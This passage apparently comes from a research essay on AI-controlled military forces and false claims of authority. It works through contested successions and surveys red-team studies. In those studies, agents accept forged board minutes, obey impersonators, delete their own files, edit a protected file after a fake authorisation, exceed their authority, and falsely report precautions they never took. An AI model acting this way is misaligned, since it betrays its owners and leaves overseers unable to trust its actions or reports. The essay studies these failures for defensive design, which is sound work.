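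A faction could also mislead the force with accurate images by choosing where it looks and for how long. If the government stationed its drones for four months above one immigration office that attracted protests every night, the force would have an accurate record of continual disorder and no record of the quiet streets nearby. The judges in the Portland case disagreed over a similar choice, whether to consider the days around the order or the whole summer. Someone has to set that period in advance for a machine, and whoever sets it largely determines what the machine will find.

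False information could also lead the force not to act. An invader that jammed the border sensors, or fed them old footage of empty roads, might convince the force that a real emergency was a pretext. If designers let the machines refuse an order whenever their own evidence was weak, a foreign enemy would have a reason to interfere with that evidence.

By arriving, the force can also change the facts it is supposed to check. California told Breyer that the deployment would spread fear and cause more unrest in Los Angeles, and he found that the troops were inflaming tensions with protesters. If he was right, a force that rechecked the emergency every week would count disorder it had caused as a reason to stay.

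## Rushed or irregular succession

The second clause of the specimen rule requires the sender to hold the office that may give the order. This is usually easy to apply because nobody disputes who the president is, but it becomes difficult in the hours after a president dies, resigns, falls ill or loses office. A faction that gets its candidate into the register of office-holders during those hours doesn't need to steal a key, because officials will issue the new president a genuine credential.

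### How command passes

Command normally passes in five steps. The office falls vacant, the law names a successor, a legislature or other body holds any vote the law requires, the successor takes an oath, and the armed forces and the rest of the state recognise the new commander.

| Step | What a machine could check | How a faction can falsify or skip it |
|---|---|---|
| Vacancy | A death certificate, resignation letter, medical report or vote | Forge the letter, extract it by force, or hold the president and declare that he has abandoned his post |
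| Successor | A list of offices in order | Force out everyone ahead of its candidate |
| Vote | The number present and the count | Meet without a quorum, keep members away, or dispute the threshold |
| Oath | A recording or official notice | Find one willing official to hear it |
| Recognition | Statements by commanders, courts and foreign governments | Announce recognition early, so that others follow |

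Lawful successions can skip steps too. Lyndon Johnson took the oath aboard an aircraft about an hour and a half after President John F. Kennedy's death in 1963, but by the usual view he had already become president. A force that required an oath before recognizing a new commander would have had no commander during that time.

The law may also leave a step unclear. At the American constitutional convention of 1787, the delegate John Dickinson asked "who is to be the judge" of a president's disability, and the records contain no reply, according to the National Constitution Center. In South Korea, Prime Minister Han Duck-soo became acting president when the National Assembly impeached Yoon in December 2024, and two weeks later 192 of its 300 members voted to impeach Han as well. Impeachment takes 151 votes for a prime minister and 200 for a president, and the parties disagreed about which number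 applied to an acting president. Han stepped aside, and the Constitutional Court did not confirm until March 2025 that 151 was enough.

Each general recognises a new leader partly because he expects the other generals to. If a rule-bound force accepted a new commander as soon as the register changed, many generals would probably follow. Speed therefore helps a faction in two ways. The force must respond to the new commander's first order within minutes or hours, long before a court can examine the succession, and its obedience then makes the succession harder to reverse.

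### Honduras, 2009

President Manuel Zelaya of Honduras planned a poll for 28 June 2009 on whether to call an assembly to rewrite the constitution, and defied court orders to stop. On 24 June he dismissed the head of the armed forces, General Romeo Vásquez, who had refused to help with the poll. The Supreme Court reinstated Vásquez the next day, and on 26 June it secretly issued a warrant for Zelaya's arrest.

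Early on 28 June, soldiers seized Zelaya at his home and flew him to Costa Rica instead of taking him to a judge. A power cut of at least five hours kept radio and television from reporting the coup, according to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. That morning the secretary of Congress read out a letter in which Zelaya supposedly resigned because of "political erosion" and ill health. Zelaya, speaking from Costa Rica, called it a forgery. In a supposedly unanimous vote, Congress then passed Decree 141-09, which removed him and made its own president, Roberto Micheletti, president of the country for the rest of the term. Micheletti then declared a state of emergency and imposed curfews, according to an Inter-American Court document published by CEJIL, a human rights law group.

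The resignation letter was inconsistent with the decree removing the president, since Congress had no need to remove a president who had already resigned. A careful AI system might have detected this. But both documents led to the same successor, and a system that required only one valid ground for succession would have accepted the decree even after rejecting the letter.

Micheletti's supporters had a reasonable legal case. Zelaya had disobeyed the courts, prosecutors had drawn up charges including treason, and Micheletti was next in line because the vice-president had resigned to run for president. The Law Library of the US Congress reported in 2009 that the Honduran Congress and courts had acted within their country's law as they understood it, although the army had broken the constitution by taking Zelaya abroad. However, the charges were dated 25 June, and prosecutors did not make them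 public until 30 June, as CEJIL's document also records.

Two years later, a truth commission found the coup unconstitutional but blamed Zelaya for ignoring the Supreme Court, and noted that the constitution contained no formal judicial process for removing him (JURIST, *Honduras truth commission says coup against Zelaya was unconstitutional*, 2011). It also found that Congress had exceeded its powers, according to the summary in the U.S. Institute of Peace's *Truth Commission*. In *HRF Finds Truth Commission Report Conclusive and Balanced* (2011), the Human Rights Foundation disputed the claim that Honduras had no way to try a president. Zelaya told reporters that he had never broken any law.

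A force under the specimen rule would have refused to join the arrest at dawn, because Zelaya was still its commander and had not ordered it. It would have started enforcing Micheletti's curfew once the register recorded the decree. Requiring foreign recognition would have prevented the force from enforcing the curfew, since no foreign government recognised Micheletti during his seven months in office, according to The Tico Times (2011). But the force would then have answered to Zelaya, who was in exile until September and then sheltered in the Brazilian embassy in the capital.

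### Bolivia, 2019

Bolivia's President Evo Morales resigned on 10 November 2019. He had claimed another term in an election that the Organization of American States called fraudulent, protests had spread, and the head of the armed forces had publicly suggested that he resign. The vice-president and the presidents of both legislative chambers, all from his party, the MAS, also resigned, which left no one in the constitution's line of succession.

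Jeanine Áñez, an opposition politician, was the Senate's second vice-president. On 12 November she called a session, but the MAS held a large majority and its members stayed away, some saying they feared for their safety. Without a quorum, she declared herself head of the Senate and then president of Bolivia. The Constitutional Court endorsed her within hours, in a press statement that cited its 2001 opinion that succession is automatic.

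If succession is automatic, it needs no vote and therefore no quorum. Áñez's supporters add that the Senate's rules let its vice-presidents stand in for an absent president, and that the MAS majority later passed, and she signed, the law for new elections. Her critics reply that the 2001 opinion concerned a vice-president who was next in line. Automatic succession could pass the presidency to the head of the Senate but could not make Áñez head of the Senate. She also had the practical argument that somebody had to govern.

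Áñez replaced the head of the armed forces the day after she took office. On 14 November she signed a decree that shielded soldiers from prosecution for using force in certain circumstances while restoring order. By 19 November about 20 protesters had died in two confrontations with soldiers and police, at Sacaba and Senkata.

The courts took much longer. Police arrested Áñez in March 2021, and in June 2022 a court sentenced her to ten years in prison for how she had taken the presidency. In November 2025 seven of the nine Supreme Court justices annulled the sentence because of due-process violations and ordered a political trial instead (Associated Press, 2025). WTOP's *Bolivia’s former interim president Jeanine Áñez freed from prison* (2025) quotes the argument that a "state of constitutional necessity" protected her actions. The Supreme Court's president also gave the narrower reason that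 the criminal law had changed since the events (Keystone-SDA's *Prison sentence against Bolivia's ex-President Áñez overturned* (2025)).

The annulment therefore didn't clearly settle whether she had become president lawfully. LatinNews' *Áñez released days before change of government* (2025) describes the two sides as still divided, with the MAS calling her succession a coup and conservatives insisting that she was next in line. She was convicted while the MAS governed and freed as it left power, so it is hard to see either ruling as purely legal.

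A force that required a quorum would have had no commander after 12 November, so it could not have followed Áñez's orders to confront the protesters, or anyone's orders to protect them from each other. If it had instead deferred to the Constitutional Court, it would have obeyed her on the evening of 12 November, as the human army did.

### Venezuela, January 2026

American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas on 3 January 2026 and took him to New York to face drug trafficking charges. That night the Constitutional Chamber of Venezuela's supreme court, which had briefly claimed the legislature's powers in 2017, ordered Vice-President Delcy Rodríguez to take over as acting president, although nobody had petitioned it to rule.

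The Tribunal Supremo de Justicia (2026) argued that a foreign attack had created an emergency that the constitution does not literally foresee. It relied on Article 234, which covers a president's temporary absence, and Article 239, under which the vice-president fills in. The magistrates called Maduro's absence "forced", said they were not deciding whether it was temporary or permanent, and ordered immediate notice to the military high command.

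This case was fairly strong for the first night. Maduro was less than four years into his term, and at that stage the vice-president takes charge whether the president's absence is temporary or permanent. Even José Ignacio Hernández, who once acted as a lawyer for the opposition's rival government, accepts in *Constitutional Authoritarian Populism in Venezuela after Maduro* (2026) that she would have been the right stand-in if Maduro had been legitimately elected.

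The dispute is mostly about how long Rodríguez may stay. *What the Venezuelan Constitution Says When the President is Absent* (Caracas Chronicles, 2026) explains that a temporary absence lasts 90 days, which the National Assembly can extend by another 90, while a permanent one requires an election within 30 days. The court instead used the term "forced" absence, which appears nowhere in the constitution and so has no deadline. Juan Carlos Apitz, a Venezuelan law dean, told El País (*Delcy Rodríguez, tres meses en la presidencia de Venezuela*, 2026) that the court had deliberately avoided the other two labels. Hernández notes that the chamber did something similar in 2013, when Hugo Chávez was ill in Cuba and it let Maduro stand in for him without declaring a vacancy.

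The armed forces accepted the order quickly. Defence Minister Vladimir Padrino López endorsed it on television the next day (Buenos Aires Times, *Venezuelan military recognises Maduro's VP Delcy Rodríguez as acting president*, 2026). Rodríguez took the oath on 5 January, and the forces formally recognised her as commander-in-chief at a ceremony in Caracas on 28 January (Xinhua, *Venezuela's armed forces recognize acting president as commander-in-chief*, 2026). At the ceremony, Padrino swore "absolute" loyalty and subordination to her, ZOL FM reported. She has since moved him to the agriculture ministry.

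The order sets no time limit, although early press reports described a 90-day appointment. The 90 days ran out in April without a public vote to extend them, and by then Washington had recognised Rodríguez as "sole Head of State" (Los Angeles Times' *Venezuela’s Delcy Rodríguez remains acting president after her initial 90-day appointment expired* (2026)). The 180 days ran out in early July. In August the ruling party stopped calling her "acting" president, according to Infobae's *El chavismo dejó de identificar a Delcy Rodríguez como “encargada”* (2026). On 3 December there was still no election date, and nobody had declared the presidency vacant. The Rio Times' *Venezuela Still Has No Election Date* (2026) reports that under Washington's plan Rodríguez would declare the vacancy herself after the top court and the electoral authority are renewed.

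A force that followed only the order would still obey Rodríguez, because the order never expires. A force that enforced the constitution's time limits would have stopped obeying her by early July, about nine days after an earthquake that killed more than 2,500 people (MercoPress' *Six months after Maduro's capture, Rodríguez's interim mandate expires after the quake* (2026)). It would also have had no obvious successor to obey. When Rodríguez travelled to a climate summit in Turkey, Caraota Digital's *¿Quién se queda a cargo en ausencia de Delcy Rodríguez?* noted that she had not named a vice-president after 313 days.

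A rival claimant, Edmundo González, whom many consider the real winner of the 2024 election, called himself commander-in-chief after Maduro's capture and appealed to the armed forces to enforce the result he claimed, Atlas News reported. A rule-bound AI force could have sided with him only if its designers had let it question the official result.

### Section 4 of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment

The United States has a detailed procedure for taking power from a president who cannot or will not admit that he is unable to govern. Section 4 of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment, ratified in 1967, works as follows:

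1. The vice-president and a majority of the heads of the executive departments, at present eight of fifteen, declare in writing to the leaders of both houses of Congress that the president is unable to discharge his powers and duties. The vice-president immediately becomes acting president.
2. The president may reply in writing that no inability exists.
3. The vice-president and a majority of the department heads then have four days to repeat their declaration. If they don't, the president takes his powers back.
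4. If they do, Congress has 21 days to decide. The vice-president stays in charge only if two-thirds of each house agree. Otherwise the president resumes his powers.

If every member voted, the vice-president would need 290 representatives and 67 senators, so 34 senators could restore the president. Congress gets up to 48 hours to assemble if it is not in session, so a dispute could last 27 days from the president's reply. Nobody has ever used Section 4.

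The specimen rule would go wrong at the first step. Just Security's *How the Twenty-Fifth Amendment Applies Today* (2026) explains that Section 4 takes away a president's powers without removing him from office. If the force read the second clause literally, it would keep accepting the president's orders, because he still holds the office, and would reject those of the acting president, who is still vice-president. Designers could fix this by having the register record who holds the powers, but they would also need to decide when the entry changes. Power passes when the declaration is sent, before anyone receives it, so for a while the president could sign orders without knowing he had lost the authority to give them.

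Two people could each claim command during the four days after a president who has been declared unable to serve replies that he is fit. The Twenty-fifth Amendment provides that he "shall resume" his powers "unless" the vice-president and department heads object in time. The usual reading, which the National Constitution Center follows, is that the vice-president keeps control in the meantime. But a programmer could easily write a rule that restored the president as soon as he replied and suspended him again if the objection arrived. The president could use the interval to dismiss the department heads whose signatures the objection needs, and order the force to keep them out of their offices. If the software accepted both claimants, it would treat contradictory orders as equally valid and probably obey the latest one.

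Plotters could also abuse the procedure, since a vice-president and eight department heads could take command from a healthy president merely by sending the declaration. According to Just Security, Section 4 is extraordinarily difficult to invoke because these officials are usually the president's allies and appointees. The voting thresholds also favour him if he contests the declaration. But he must write to Congress to do so, and if the plotters kept him from communicating, neither the four-day nor the 21-day clock would start.

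### Waiting periods

Designers could make the force refuse a new commander's orders to deploy inside the country for a fixed period after the commander takes over. This would work best against a false claim that the office is vacant. Zelaya denied the resignation letter on the day Congress heard it, and the false report of Hitler's death in 1944 lasted only a few hours. Waiting would have helped much less in Bolivia, where everyone could see that the chamber was half empty, or in Venezuela, where the main defect appeared only after 90 days.

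Suppose that half of the remaining false claims that the presidency is vacant are discovered every 12 hours. If the force waited 12 hours before accepting a successor, half of the false claims would get through. A 24-hour wait would let through a quarter and a 48-hour wait a sixteenth, so each extra day catches fewer. Meanwhile, the chance that the country needs the force while it has no commander rises with every hour. These figures are only an illustration, but they favour a wait of a day or two over one of several weeks. A faction that held the president and everyone who had seen him could keep the deception hidden through either wait.

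A real vacancy can be dangerous almost at once. Senator Birch Bayh, the main drafter of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment, gave the example of a president who is unconscious for 30 minutes while missiles are flying towards the country. In March 1981, after a gunman shot President Ronald Reagan, surgeons operated on him while Vice-President George Bush was flying back to Washington. Aides had drafted letters to transfer power, but nobody sent them. Secretary of State Alexander Haig told reporters that he was in control at the White House, although he was behind the vice-president and the leaders of both houses of Congress in the line of succession.

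Limiting the wait to deployments inside the country would leave the force free to respond to missiles. But a lawful successor whose predecessor had just been murdered by plotters in the capital would still have to wait before deploying the force against them, and the plotters would know exactly how long they had.

The rules also have to settle who, if anyone, commands the force during the wait. Leaving the old president in charge makes sense if his resignation looks doubtful, but it is dangerous after a lawful removal. Yoon lost his powers on the evening the National Assembly impeached him, 11 days after he had sent soldiers into its building, and a waiting period would have kept him in command for longer. The other option is to leave the force without a commander until the wait ends, which is a form of stand-down.

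The wait could end early if the outgoing president confirmed his resignation through a channel his successor did not control. If the president had died, doctors and officials with no tie to the successor could confirm the death, though a government under attack might need most of a day to find them.

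## How AI agents and automated systems have handled false authority

AI agents, programs in which a language model takes actions such as sending email or spending money, have already received false documents about who was in charge of them. These cases occurred in shops, offices and laboratories. No rule-bound AI force has ever had to decide whether a president's resignation letter was genuine, so the evidence bears only indirectly on armed machines.

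### The vending machine

In mid-November 2025, journalists in New York began buying snacks from a vending machine run by an AI agent called Claudius. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes the trial, which Anthropic had proposed. The start-up Andon Labs built the machine, a cabinet and a fridge with a touch screen and no locks or sensors. Claudius started with $1,000 and instructions to make a profit. It chose products, set prices and haggled with staff in a workplace chat. A reporter stocked the shelves and at first approved each purchase.

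The first version ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. While only a handful of staff could talk to it, it refused to buy a PlayStation or sell cigarettes. Then the newspaper let nearly 70 journalists into the chat. One of them, Katherine Long, got it to announce a two-hour giveaway of everything in the machine after more than 140 messages. Her colleague Rob Barry invented a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, told it that it was breaking the rule, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. It cut every price to zero. It also bought the PlayStation and a live fish and gave them away. By then it had lost more than $1,000.

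Anthropic replaced it with a version running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could place orders of up to $80 without approval. It also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to supervise Claudius. For a while, Claudius rejected requests for lower prices. Long then forged a document stating that the business existed partly to bring fun to the newspaper's staff, and the minutes of a board meeting. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and stopped all sales for profit.

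Both agents caught the forgery at first. Claudius warned Seymour that the minutes appeared fabricated and looked like an attempt to usurp its authority. Seymour replied that Claudius should accept no instructions based on them until one of four named people confirmed the meeting on the record. After more discussion, Seymour accepted the board's decision, and everything was free again. The newspaper mentions no confirmation from any of the four. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* reported that both agents accepted the resolution without question, but the published chat shows that they questioned it first.

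Seymour's demand was a reasonable independent check, and better than anything the Florida prison officials did to check the forged court orders they received. It failed because it was only a sentence in a conversation, and nothing in the software stopped the agents from dropping it. Even if the software had enforced it, it might have failed, because one of the four people Seymour named was apparently Rob Barry, who had invented the earlier rule and could well have confirmed the meeting for fun. The supervising agent wasn't much of a safeguard either, since it learned about the minutes from the agent it supervised.

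Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have gone wrong because its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, had filled up. Models lose track of their goals and limits more easily when the history is long. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, added that the newsroom version had fewer guardrails than the one customers use, and that earlier models would have done far worse. These explanations are plausible, but the trial didn't test them.

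Anthropic's own office kiosk did better. The Decoder reports that it began to make a profit after software updates and tighter controls, although its agents still fell for an illegal trade in onion futures. No one seems to have published a repeat of the forged minutes with a newer model, so the evidence on newer models comes from other tasks.

### Agents that obeyed strangers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, a chat server, file storage and the ability to run commands on their own machines. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make them misbehave. Each agent had an owner, and the researchers wanted to know, among other things, whether it would obey anyone else.

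The agents carried out most requests from strangers that did not look harmful, even when the request made no sense for the owner. One researcher claimed to be short of time and obtained from one agent a list of 124 email records, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine messages. Another agent refused to disclose a Social Security number in an email, but when asked for the whole email, it sent the email with the number included.

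A researcher impersonated an AI agent's owner by changing his display name to the owner's in a channel where the agent had already refused him. The agent noticed that his user ID, which does not change with the name, was the same as before, and refused again. When he opened a new private channel under the same false name, the agent accepted him as the owner. It deleted its own memory and configuration files on his orders and let him reassign administrative access. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's standing instructions. The credential clause of the specimen rule does something similar and would presumably have stopped him.

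A researcher persuaded one agent to write a "constitution" for the chat server with him. The agent stored a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher could still edit the text. He added "holidays" on which the agent was supposed to behave in particular ways. The agent then tried to shut down other agents, removed people from the server, sent unauthorised emails and shared the constitution with other agents. It was following rules it had accepted, but the researcher had since changed them. A rule-bound force that consulted an outside register or statute would be similarly exposed to anyone who could amend that text. Signing the text would reveal an outsider's edit, but it would not help against an amendment that a legislature had passed for a faction.

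The agents also refused some requests, including ones to help fake the sender of an email or tamper directly with data. One agent warned another that a researcher's requests looked like manipulation, and the two agreed on a more cautious policy. Another agent gave in to a researcher who kept demanding that it leave the server, but stayed once its owner told it to. This correction was possible only because the owner was free to speak.

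Shapira and colleagues looked for vulnerabilities and did not estimate how common they are. Their agents also had few restrictions and could rewrite their own operating instructions, which a military designer would be unlikely to allow.

### How often current models accept claimed authority

Several teams published measurements in the autumn of 2026. Agents' resistance to false authority ranged from almost perfect to almost nonexistent, depending largely on what the agent had to work out for itself. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026) points out that knowing who sent a message does not settle whether its claims are true.

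Models resisted false authority best when separate software had already checked whether the person was verified. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, had seven models act as customer-support agents. The agents were allowed to change a customer's email address only if a system message reported that the customer had passed verification. Simulated customers who had not passed claimed authority, said that others agreed with them, cited sources or repeated themselves. Five models, including two versions of GPT-6, each had 960 such conversations and never made the change. They also carried out at least 98 per cent of verified requests.

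The other two models were less reliable. Ministral 3B, the smallest in its family, broke the policy in 36 per cent of conversations where a customer claimed authority, and in at most 5 per cent under any other kind of pressure. Ministral 8B rarely broke it but refused half of the verified customers, and in a fifth of cases it reported a change it had not made.

Basta and colleagues also tried to talk the same models out of their answers to exam questions. Llama 3.3 70B abandoned correct answers in at least 96 per cent of conversations under pressure, yet it never broke the verification policy. A model that gives up correct answers under pressure can therefore still hold to a fixed condition, which is encouraging for anyone writing conditions like the specimen rule's. But the system message in the experiment was always true. A credential check could produce such a message, whereas no software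 can report so simply that an emergency is lawful.

Forceful wording had little effect. Citing a source the model could not look up had more, making five of the seven models more likely to give in and four worse at telling a valid correction from a false one. A faction's legal memorandum would probably contain plenty of citations, although a force could carry its own law library to check them. Telling models to change their answers only for good reasons mostly made them less likely to change them at all, even when the user was right.

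Models did much worse when they had to judge a stranger's story in conversation. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) simulated a personal assistant with access to payments, messages and other applications. Another AI model played a fraudster who impersonated people the user trusted and invoked authority or urgency to get money or passwords. Some fraudsters also put false instructions to the agent in their messages. The 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, drew on real fraud cases. The table gives results for the Chinese tasks.

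| Model | Frauds that succeeded | Frauds that succeeded with false instructions added | Checkable claims the agent checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 with a safety prompt | 0.6% | 45.0% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 75.0% | 82.5% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 86.2% | 9.9% |
| Qwen3-8B after training against simulated frauds | 38.8% | 51.3% | 24.7% |

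The share of claims checked excludes frauds that used false instructions. The team did not test GPT-6 in English. The untrained models it did test in English fell for between 38.8 and 94.4 per cent of the frauds.

Checking more claims did not always protect a model from fraud. DeepSeek-v4 checked more claims than any other model without a safety prompt and still lost three times out of four, while GPT-6 checked few and lost least often. GPT-6 seems to have done well mainly by refusing. Every task was a fraud, so a model that refused everybody would have scored perfectly, but an army that refused every order would be useless. Basta and colleagues' test is the better guide on this point because it also counted genuine customers turned away.

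A few sentences of safety instructions cut GPT-5.4's losses almost to nothing, but its losses rose again when the fraudsters added false instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 lost less often when the false instructions were added, perhaps because they made the fraud easier to recognize. Agents also falsely claimed to have taken precautions, such as calling the police. Claude Opus 4.6 made 195 unfounded claims that it had taken some action across the Chinese tasks. If a military system behaved like this, its report that it had confirmed an order with the court would be weak evidence without a record from the court.

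He and colleagues varied what an agent could learn by checking. In the easier tasks, the user's relatives could truthfully deny the fraudster's story. In harder ones, the agent could reach nobody, and in the hardest, the fraudster's accomplices answered and confirmed the story. The hardest tasks resemble phoning a captured court, where more checking gives the agent more reasons to comply.

Forged permission can also lead a model to break a standing rule. *The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) gave three recent models programming tasks that they could complete only by editing a file they had been told to leave alone. Some runs included a message falsely claiming that somebody in charge had authorised the edit. Claude Fable 5.1 refused in all 20 of its runs, giving the restriction priority over a message of doubtful origin. GPT-5.6 Sol edited the file in two of its seven runs with unrestricted tools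 and in none of its other eleven. Gemini 3.8 Flash edited the file in one of its 14 runs and immediately reversed the change.

These samples are too small to give reliable rates, but all three violations followed a claim of authority. No model edited the file when told that another agent had done so and gone unpunished. In one run, Sol looked up the software project's public history before deciding, though nobody had told it to.

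Agents also exceed their authority when no one has deceived them. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tested four models on 286 tasks and found that they exceeded their authority in 19.2 per cent of 6,864 runs. Ordinary pressures caused more overstepping than malicious instructions did, and having the model reason for longer did not consistently help. Asking the person in charge before finishing did help. This check would help a rule-bound force avoid its own mistakes, but it would not stop a president who wanted the force to overstep.

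### AI models as judges

A force that interpreted emergency laws and court rulings would need legal judgement as well as scepticism about the messages it received. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) compared GPT-4o with 31 American federal judges, using an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had already run on judges and law students. Participants decided an appeal in a war crimes case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The experiment's four versions varied whether the case file portrayed the defendant sympathetically or unsympathetically, and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent or conflicted with it.

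A judge who cares only about the law should respond to precedent and ignore sympathy. GPT-4o and the law students did that, but the federal judges responded to sympathy and much less to precedent. Posner and Saran (2025) report in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Claude drafted and they edited, that they also tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and told it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

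This result matters for Davidson's good-faith test, which relies on an AI system to predict how honest judges would rule. GPT-4o predicted real judges badly because it kept giving the textbook answer. That might help the test, since the textbook answer could be closer to what honest judges ought to say. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a model that predicts real judges better might also reproduce their willingness to depart from the textbook answer.

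Posner and Saran's later paper, *Silicon Formalism*, used a lawsuit over a car accident in which the court had to choose which jurisdiction's law applied. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, versions of the case differed in where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law was a rule or a standard. GPT-5 applied the law correctly every time, while 61 federal judges made mistakes. The judges followed the law somewhat more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant.

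Designers often prefer rules to standards because standards leave room for influence, but GPT-5 was no easier to influence under the standard than under a rule. This supports giving a machine some discretion. However, Posner and Saran could mark the answers because lawyers broadly agree on how the standard applies to a car accident. Nobody has a comparable set of agreed answers for judging whether a court whose members have just been replaced is acting in good faith.

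Lawyers call this style of judging formalism, meaning that the decision follows only from the legal materials. A formalist system ignores a general's popularity, a weeping crowd or a president's personal appeal, because none of them is a legal reason. A faction also can't coerce it by threatening its family. However, the legal materials come from institutions, and a faction that controls those institutions can write them. GPT-4o changed its decision when the researchers changed the precedent, as a judge arguably should. A model that did the same in El Salvador would have followed the new magistrates' ruling on re-election.

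The experiments did not test whether a model would consider who wrote a precedent, or why. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports on an April 2026 lecture in which Posner said that AI models learn the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in published opinions, and not the motives and pressures behind it. A captured court also publishes formal reasoning. He also warned that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision, so an inspector who read a force's explanation for accepting a ruling could not be sure it was the real reason.

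Posner thinks human judges will and should remain. He pointed out that law students are as rigid as the models, and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. Yet the judges in Pakistan and Madagascar who departed from the text ruled in favour of men who commanded soldiers. The flexibility that allows judges to show mercy to a defendant also allows them to accommodate a colonel. Neither experiment measured how judges behave when they are afraid.

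### The Beanstalk emergency vote

The closest real example of a machine that obeys authority conditions without judgement comes from Beanstalk, a digital currency project on Ethereum, a public network where programs hold and move money automatically. Beanstalk's users voted on proposals, and those who had deposited more got more votes. Each proposal was a program, which the system ran if the vote passed.

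Beanstalk had an emergency procedure for urgent changes. According to the security firm Halborn, it let a proposal take effect after only 24 hours if two-thirds of the votes supported it. In April 2022 somebody met those conditions as follows:

1. The attacker deposited enough of the currency to gain the right to make proposals, and submitted two that would transfer the project's funds. The security company Sophos describes the cover story as a $250,000 donation to a Ukraine relief appeal.
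2. The attacker waited for the 24 hours to pass.
3. On 17 April the attacker took out a flash loan, which a borrower must repay within the same transaction, and deposited the money to obtain votes.
4. The borrowed votes exceeded two-thirds of the total, so the attacker invoked the emergency procedure. The program ran the proposal and paid out the funds.
5. The attacker withdrew the deposit and repaid the loan before the transaction ended.

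The attacker took $181 million and kept $76 million, according to Halborn. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* puts the loss at about $182 million. The developers' own report, Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), gives about $77 million, but counts only users' assets other than Beanstalk's own currency. Accounts of the loan differ more. Sophos puts it at close to $100 million, CertiK lists $350 million in one currency alone, and Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* gives a total of over $1 billion.

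The votes were genuine and passed the threshold, the attacker observed the waiting period, and nobody stole a key. According to The Paypers, the project's leaders blamed the way Beanstalk measured votes, which was to count those people held at that instant instead of those they held at a fixed earlier time. The designers presumably required two-thirds because that many votes would represent people with a lasting stake in the project. But the program checked only the number of votes, and the attacker had enough for the length of one transaction.

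A faction could briefly control a legislature by keeping opponents out of the chamber for one vote, and an AI force that counted only the votes cast would treat the result as valid.

The 24-hour wait did not protect the project either. Both proposals were open to inspection, but nobody stopped them. A waiting period only helps if somebody examines the proposal closely, and one that seems to give money to Ukraine may not attract close attention. The developers shut off voting and paused the system after the money was gone.

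An earlier audit had not caught the flaw. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that the auditor, Omniscia, said the code in use differed from the code it had examined. The developers disputed this. If Omniscia was right, the software changed after the audit. A military could have the same problem with an AI force updated after passing its tests.

### Military systems and stronger attackers

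None of these systems was built to withstand an organised attempt to seize a state. A competent military would keep the conditions for valid authority in separate software that the AI model could not edit or reason its way around, accept orders only through closed channels, and require a digital signature. Such a system would never have received Katherine Long's forged minutes or messages from a stranger using the owner's name. The failure rates of personal assistants therefore can't be used to estimate those of a military force. Basta and colleagues' results suggest that a good model with a reliable verification signal might fail very rarely.

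The attackers were also much weaker than a real faction would be. Long was a journalist with a fake PDF, and the fraudsters in He and colleagues' tests were AI models with information about one household. A defence minister or a president would have genuine credentials, staff who maintain the registers, and lawyers to write the legal documents. The protections that would have stopped Long would do little against such people. Thousands of machines sharing one model might all accept the same false claim at once, which the tests of individual agents did not measure.

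Most of these experiments also treat one person or policy as legitimate and test whether an impostor can bypass it. Shapira and colleagues' agents were supposed to obey their owners, and Zhang's models the original restriction. A captured court or a president staging an emergency is like an owner who has turned against the system's purpose, and refusing that owner would count as a failure in most of these tests. Running them on a hardened military system would measure how well it keeps outsiders out, but not how it responds to a disloyal president.

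## How human officers have handled orders of doubtful legality

Military law is clear about plainly criminal orders but gives officers much less guidance on orders that might be lawful. Presidents or plotters sent soldiers orders of doubtful legality in Turkey in 2016, Peru in 2022 and South Korea in 2024, and all three attempts to take power failed. Few officers openly refused, while many more stalled, asked questions, misunderstood what was happening or waited to see what other units would do. South Korean prosecutors disagree about which of these one colonel did.

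### What the law asks of an officer

American courts-martial presume that an order is lawful, and a soldier who refuses one "disobeys at his own peril". Ghiotto's *(Un)lawful Orders* quotes this phrase from the appeal of a man who had refused an anthrax vaccination. The court upheld his conviction, for which he had been sentenced to 30 days' confinement and a bad-conduct discharge.

The duty to refuse is narrower. A soldier who kills prisoners cannot use his orders as a defence if he knew they were unlawful, or if any person of ordinary sense would have known. In October 1956 Israeli border police shot dead nearly 50 Arab villagers from Kafr Qasim who were coming home from work after the start of a curfew they had not heard about. An Israeli judge then gave the best-known description of a manifestly unlawful order when he wrote that a black flag flies over it. Platoon commanders in nearby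 villages had received the same order to shoot, and most let people go home.

| The order is | An officer who obeys | An officer who refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | Is safe | Can go to prison |
| Unlawful, but not obviously | Usually has a defence | Should win at trial, if the judge agrees |
| Manifestly unlawful | Can go to prison | Is safe in law |

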